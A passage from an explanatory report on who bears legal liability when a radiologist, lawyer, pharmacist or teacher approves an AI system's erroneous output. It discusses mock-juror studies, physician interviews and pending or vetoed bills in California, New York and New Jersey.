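Many teachers object that AI grading can't take account of a student's circumstances, such as illness or trouble at home, and better accuracy would not remove that objection. About three in four of the Greek teachers who wrote comments expressing reservations raised it. Considering a student's circumstances can be humane, but it also leaves room for a teacher's prejudices. Another registered trial, *Teacher Biases and AI*, has teachers mark the same work under different student names, with and without AI, to test whether the software reduces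 or increases differences in their marks.

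## Who answers for the harm when a professional approved the AI's output

A man arrives at an emergency room with signs of a stroke. Software marks his brain scan as normal. A radiologist looks at the scan, agrees and signs the report, so nobody treats the bleeding in his brain, and he suffers permanent damage. In the United States he could sue the radiologist, her employer and the software's developer, but he would have to prove something different against each.

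### The radiologist

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that American and German malpractice law require much the same proof. The doctor must have owed the patient a duty of care and breached it, and the breach must have caused the patient's injury.

The radiologist owed him a duty because she read his scan. Breach is harder to prove, since even careful radiologists sometimes miss things. But jurors may not excuse a miss. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that jurors are hard to persuade once someone has pointed out the abnormality and they can see it for themselves.

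The software's result doesn't excuse her, because her job was to read the scan herself. But her lawyer can present it as evidence that the bleeding was hard to see. The patient's lawyer will want the logs, which may show that she had the scan open for only a few seconds.

The patient must also show that an earlier diagnosis would have helped. Suppose prompt treatment prevents the damage in 40% of patients like him. He would then probably have suffered it even with prompt treatment, and in many states his claim would fail even if the radiologist was careless. Other states would let him recover some compensation for the lost chance.

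### The employer

An employer is normally liable for its employees' negligence at work, so if the radiologist was careless, the patient can usually collect from her employer. That may not be the hospital, because many American radiologists work for separate practices. Some courts still hold the hospital responsible if an emergency patient reasonably assumed that the doctor was on its staff.

The hospital itself can also be negligent. It may have bought the software without testing it on its own scanners, ignored reports of missed bleeds, or set a pace that left radiologists no time to examine scans properly. In California, a patient might cite AB 1979 as evidence of what a careful hospital does, even though licensing boards do most of the enforcement. A claim against the hospital fits better when the radiologist did her best under bad conditions. But the evidence is in purchasing files and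 internal complaints, which are harder to get and interpret than one radiologist's report.

### The developer

A product liability claim requires that a defect in the product's design, manufacture or warnings caused the injury. One missed bleed doesn't prove a defect, because a tool that detects 95% of bleeds misses 5% even when it works as designed.

The patient could argue that the developer should have set the software to flag more scans. In many states he would need to show that this setting was practical, and the developer would answer that more flags mean more false alarms. He could instead argue that the warnings were inadequate, but the manufacturer of a medical product generally has to warn the doctor, not the patient, so disclosing the miss rate in the manual may be enough.

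Whether software counts as a product is also unsettled. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2020 paper on Britain and Ireland, reported that courts appeared reluctant to hold developers of medical AI liable. The European Union has since revised its product liability law to cover software explicitly, for products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. In the United States, FDA approval through the agency's strictest route blocks most product claims under state law, but most imaging AI reaches the market through an easier route that usually doesn't block them.

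In California, defendants who developed, modified or used AI may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to the summary of Civil Code section 1714.46 in the Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 2575* (2026). The developer in this example would not need that argument, because it can blame the radiologist.

### Dividing the blame

The developer could argue that she bears most of the fault. If the patient's losses are $2 million and the jury puts 30% of the fault on the developer, its share is $600,000. It could also argue that her failure to catch the error was a "superseding cause", an intervening event that breaks the link between the developer's mistake and the injury. If that argument succeeds, the developer owes nothing.

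An intervening mistake generally has to be unforeseeable to relieve the developer of liability. A developer would struggle to argue that it couldn't foresee a radiologist agreeing with its software when the software was wrong, given how much researchers have published on automation bias. So the defence should often fail, but the patient still has to spend time and money defeating it.

Jurors may also want to blame the software, which can't pay. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), 199 American mock jurors divided fault among the victim, the organisation that deployed an AI system, the person who used it and the system. A third of them gave the system some of the blame. The researchers then told all the jurors that the system was not a legal person and could not bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. Jurors often moved the system's share to the victim and the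 user.

Any share of the fault shifted to the victim reduces his compensation, and in many states he gets nothing once his share passes a cutoff, often 50%. Telling the mock jurors about such a cutoff rarely changed how they divided the fault. A stroke patient has usually done little to attract blame, but one who waited a day before going to the hospital might lose money this way.

### How mock jurors judge a radiologist who used AI

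In a study published in NEJM AI in June 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave more than 1,300 people a malpractice case in which a radiologist had missed either a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions of the facts. One didn't mention AI. In the others the AI had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants also learned the AI's error rate. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives these results for the brain bleed:

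| What participants were told | Sided with the patient |
| --- | --- |
| No AI involved | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and its false omission rate | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The false omission rate is the share of the AI's all-clear results that are wrong. Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as infallible, and that evidence of its errors makes them more sympathetic to the radiologist.

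The stroke patient's case matches the second row. The AI's agreement gave the radiologist little protection, since half the participants still sided against her. With fewer than 300 people in each version, the six-point difference from the first row could easily be due to chance, but the increase when the AI had found the bleed is much too large to explain that way.

A follow-up experiment tested whether the way a radiologist works affects how people judge her mistake. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that 282 participants read about a scan that AI had correctly flagged and a radiologist had wrongly cleared. In one version, she read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, she read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. Nearly 75% found that she had failed in her duty of care when she read the scan once,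 compared with 53% when she read it twice.

The radiologist made the same mistake and the patient suffered the same harm in both versions of the experiment, so participants were apparently judging her effort. A hospital could adopt double reading to protect its radiologists in court, but a second reading takes time, and the experiment doesn't show whether it would catch more bleeds.

Tacconelli and colleagues studied treatment decisions instead. Participants read about a cancer patient whose chemotherapy harmed her after a doctor had either accepted or rejected the dose an AI system recommended. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The table regroups the average ratings from 1,202 American adults by the dose the patient received.

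| Dose given | AI recommended it | AI recommended the other dose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

The AI's support added 0.42 points whichever dose the doctor gave, and giving the standard dose added 0.29. These participants therefore cared at least as much about whether the doctor had followed the AI as about whether the treatment was customary. A 2020 American experiment with the same scenario, reported in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, found a similar pattern.

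The researchers also asked 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. Like laypeople, the physicians preferred doctors to follow the AI. They gave their lowest rating, 5.31, to a doctor who had rejected standard advice, compared with 6.03 for one who had accepted it.

All of these participants read short summaries. Real jurors hear experts from both sides and then deliberate together, which might weaken or strengthen the effect. If real juries behave similarly, a radiologist who disagrees with an AI's flag has a good reason to order another test anyway, because an unnecessary test rarely leads to a lawsuit and jurors would judge her harshly for dismissing a bleed that the AI had found.

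However, fear of a lawsuit also gives a radiologist a strong reason to report a bleed that the AI missed, so liability is more likely to cause needless follow-up tests than to make radiologists keep quiet about their own findings. The incentive is more worrying with treatments, because following the AI seems to offer some protection from liability even when its recommendation is unusual.

### What physicians fear and whom patients have sued

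For *It's still 100% on me*, Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 American physicians about an imaginary AI tool that recommends drugs and doses. The physicians expected to carry the responsibility themselves. One said, "It's my license that's on the line, not the AI's."

The physicians often worried about records. When a physician clicks past one of the FDA's most serious drug warnings in a patient's electronic record, the click documents that she has considered the risk. The physicians didn't know whether opening an AI recommendation would have the same legal effect, or whether a lawyer could later use their feedback to the developer against them. One would give the tool only text already in the medical notes. Fear of liability could therefore keep physicians from telling developers about the errors that most need fixing.

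Concern about liability can also lead doctors to follow their institution's guidelines. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025), which appears to draw on ten of the same interviews, quotes a physician who said that doing so "protects you from liability". If a hospital's guidelines tell doctors to use the AI, that physician would have another reason to accept its answer.

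Nineteen volunteers can't represent the profession, and the lawsuits recorded so far don't match their fears. Mansi and Riedl (2025), in *Implications of Current Litigation on the Design of AI Tools for Healthcare*, examined 12 database entries on American lawsuits and 19 on other reported harms from medical AI. The 12 entries cover ten lawsuits, because two appear twice. None of the entries involved a claim against a physician for a decision made with AI.

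Nearly all of the suits concerned insurers that had used software to deny treatment or state agencies that had used it to cut benefits. In several of the insurance cases, the insurer had followed the software's prediction of a patient's recovery time over the judgment of the patient's own doctor. Judges often stopped the state systems fairly quickly, while the insurers' tools stayed in use longer. Several of the tools built for physicians disappeared after users complained that the tools worked badly.

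Doctors may still be at risk of such claims. Malpractice cases often settle privately, a patient may never learn that software read his scan, and the databases would miss a suit that didn't mention AI. But the record shows that anyone who concentrates on the doctor's sign-off can overlook organisations whose software affects patients without their doctor's approval.

### When the professional is a lawyer, pharmacist or teacher

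Suppose a research tool misses a recent decision that would have helped a client, and the lawyer files the brief without it. To get compensation from the lawyer, the client has to prove that the lawyer was careless and that careful work would have won her the case or more money. Lawyers call the second requirement the case within the case, because the court hearing her claim against the lawyer has to work out how the first dispute should have ended. A judge can fine a lawyer for an invented citation without any of this proof, but the fine doesn't compensate the client.

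**Pharmacists.** If an image-checking program approves the wrong pills and the pharmacist agrees, the error is easy to prove because the label names one drug and the vial contains another. The pharmacy is usually liable along with its employee. A mistake in the clinical check is harder to sue over. Many American courts have held that a pharmacist who correctly fills a valid prescription has no general duty to warn the patient about the drug's risks, though they make exceptions for dangers the pharmacist knew about. In Utah's renewal pilot, the patient could instead try to sue Doctronic, which says it has malpractice insurance.

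A student whose teacher approved a wrong AI grade can rarely sue for damages. In 1976 a California appeals court rejected a claim by a student who said he had graduated from high school reading at about a fifth-grade level. The court found no workable standard of care for teaching, saw too many other possible causes of a student's failure, and feared that such lawsuits would burden schools. Most American courts have also rejected these claims, which they call educational malpractice.

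A student may have a claim if the grading was discriminatory, and in the EU the GDPR allows compensation for damage caused by an unlawful automated decision. But a corrected grade is usually the best she can get. The school and its software vendor therefore have little financial reason to prevent errors, and an easy way to request a regrade is more important.

### The moral crumple zone

In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the person similarly protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

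One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light in the control room suggested that a valve had closed when it was stuck open. The operators took much of the blame, although the control panel's designers had given them misleading information.

The radiologist could be in a similar position. The developer set the software's sensitivity, and the hospital decided how many scans she had to read an hour, but the report carries only her name. Her insurer or employer would normally pay the damages. She could still lose her reputation, and a malpractice payment made on her behalf goes into a federal database that hospitals check before hiring.

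The term "crumple zone" doesn't fit everyone who gets into trouble over AI. A lawyer who files cases invented by AI had full control and could have looked them up, so blaming her is fair. In medicine, the crumple zone is still mainly a prediction, since Mansi and Riedl found no claims against physicians over AI-assisted decisions.

In a 2022 article on government algorithms, Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He argues that such policies make things worse, because they legitimise the use of flawed tools by promising a safeguard that doesn't work. He says they also let agencies and vendors pass responsibility to front-line staff.

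Suppose the software misses 10 of every 100 bleeds, and the hospital buys it expecting radiologists to catch 8 of those 10. That would leave 2 patients untreated. But if radiologists catch only 3 after seeing the software's all-clear, 7 patients go untreated. Without the promise of human review, the hospital might have rejected the software or demanded a better version.

Before agencies adopt an algorithm, Green wants them to justify using one at all and to show by experiment that the proposed oversight works. The public should then be able to review their case. For the hospital, this would mean planting misses in the AI's output and measuring how many its own radiologists catch.

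The main reply to Elish and Green is that a radiologist who can lose her licence has a reason to look closely. There is some evidence for this. In a study published in 2000, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that participants in a simulated flight task made fewer automation-bias errors when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance.

Holding a named professional responsible also helps the injured patient, who then knows whom to ask for an explanation and can complain to a board or sue someone who is probably insured. If responsibility were spread among a hospital, a software company and the supplier of its training data, each could blame the others while the patient waited.

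But the threat of a lawsuit against the professional helps only with errors that a motivated person could catch. It can make a radiologist look more carefully, but she still can't catch a bleed that is too faint to see, and she gets no more time per scan. It also doesn't push the developer to reduce the AI's miss rate. These limits are a reason to hold the hospital and developer liable as well. The patient would still have a named person to hold to account.

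### California's AB 2575

AB 2575 would have moved some of that responsibility. Assembly Member Liz Ortega, who wrote the bill, argued that employers press health workers to defer to AI and that the workers then take the blame when its recommendations fail. National Nurses United wanted to stop companies from using a worker as a "scapegoat". Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026, the day he signed AB 1979.

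The liability clause was narrower than that description suggests. The June version of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2575* (2026) would have barred anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed a clinical decision support system from arguing that a worker's failure to override it was a superseding cause. They could still have argued that the worker bore most of the fault. In the example above, the developer could no longer have escaped its $600,000 share entirely by blaming the radiologist, but it could have tried to persuade the jury that its share was 5% rather than 30%.

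The other main clause would have barred employers from retaliating against workers "based solely on" their decision to override the software or rely on it. Workers could have complained to the state's Labor Commissioner. This would have complemented AB 1979, since doctors have little freedom to disagree with the software if they can lose their jobs for doing so.

In the California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), a coalition of hospitals, doctors' groups and insurers argued that a hospital could face liability for disciplining or even reviewing a clinician who overrode a correct warning and harmed a patient. The bill's June text partly addressed this objection by preserving the worker's duty to meet the standard of care. A hospital could have disciplined the clinician for careless treatment, as long as the override wasn't its only reason.

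The protection has a weakness, though, because an employer that wants to punish an override can usually find a second reason, such as lateness or poor notes. Newsom also considered the "solely based on" standard impractical and said the Labor Commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge clinical care, according to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026). Neither objection concerns the liability clause, so legislators could reintroduce it separately.

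### New York's S7263

New York's S7263, a 2025 bill, deals with AI advice that no professional has approved. It would make a chatbot's operator liable if the chatbot gave substantive advice that only a licensed professional may give, in fields such as medicine, pharmacy, nursing and law. The bill was still pending in March 2026, when the law firm Jackson Lewis described it in *Can AI Chatbots Replace Lawyers* (2026).

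It would not help the stroke patient in the example, because a licensed radiologist signed his report. But if he had first asked a chatbot on the hospital's website about his sudden numbness, and it had told him to rest at home, he could sue the hospital for his actual losses, plus legal costs if the violation was wilful. The hospital would have to tell him he was talking to a machine, but it could not use that notice as a defence.

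Developers that only license their technology to an operator would be exempt. The hospital would have to recover its losses through its contract with the developer, and a small clinic may lack the bargaining power to negotiate a contract that allows this.

One objection to bills of this kind is that people who can't afford a lawyer or doctor would lose a useful source of help. Operators would probably block many questions to be safe, because the line between general information and professional advice is unclear. Jackson Lewis sees these bills as partly an effort by the professions to resist technology that changes access to their services.

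S7263 also faces a free speech objection. In November 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed a different bill, also sponsored by Senator Gonzalez, that would only have required generative AI platforms to warn users about possible errors. According to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026), she thought it might raise constitutional problems because it also covered artistic and expressive content. S7263 covers only professional advice, but it would impose damages for what a chatbot tells people, a heavier burden than a warning label.

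The bill could also leave more professionals to take the blame for AI errors. A company might avoid liability by paying a doctor to approve hundreds of chatbot answers a day. She would risk her licence with each approval.

### New Jersey's A4731

New Jersey's A4731 would give the state's Division of Consumer Affairs six months after enactment to write the model AI policy, and each licensing board would then have about nine months to adapt and adopt it. By autumn 2026, neither chamber had passed the bill, which had cleared two Assembly committees and was waiting in a third, Appropriations.

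A medical board's policy could help the stroke patient prove a breach, though it would not compensate him. If the board required radiologists to record their own reading before opening the AI's result, his lawyer could ask why this radiologist hadn't. A clear rule would also protect a radiologist who had followed it, and physicians like those Mansi and colleagues interviewed would know what they need to document.

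The commentary on Mondaq expresses doubt that one model policy can suit so many professions. A policy general enough for both physicians and engineers may give too little guidance, and one detailed enough for physicians may be wrong for engineers. The bill doesn't specify who will write the model policy or which experts the Division must consult, and it lets the Division and the boards skip the usual rulemaking procedure for the first rules. Professionals who know where AI fails in their work might therefore have little chance to comment.

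A4731 also sets no penalties, so two boards could punish similar conduct very differently. Its definition of generative AI refers to systems that work with "limited or no human oversight", which might exclude a tool if a professional reviews everything it produces. The policy wouldn't cover lawyers, because they answer to the state's Supreme Court, or teachers, because they answer to its education authorities. A board that is covered could meet its deadline by copying the model policy and changing little more than the profession's name.
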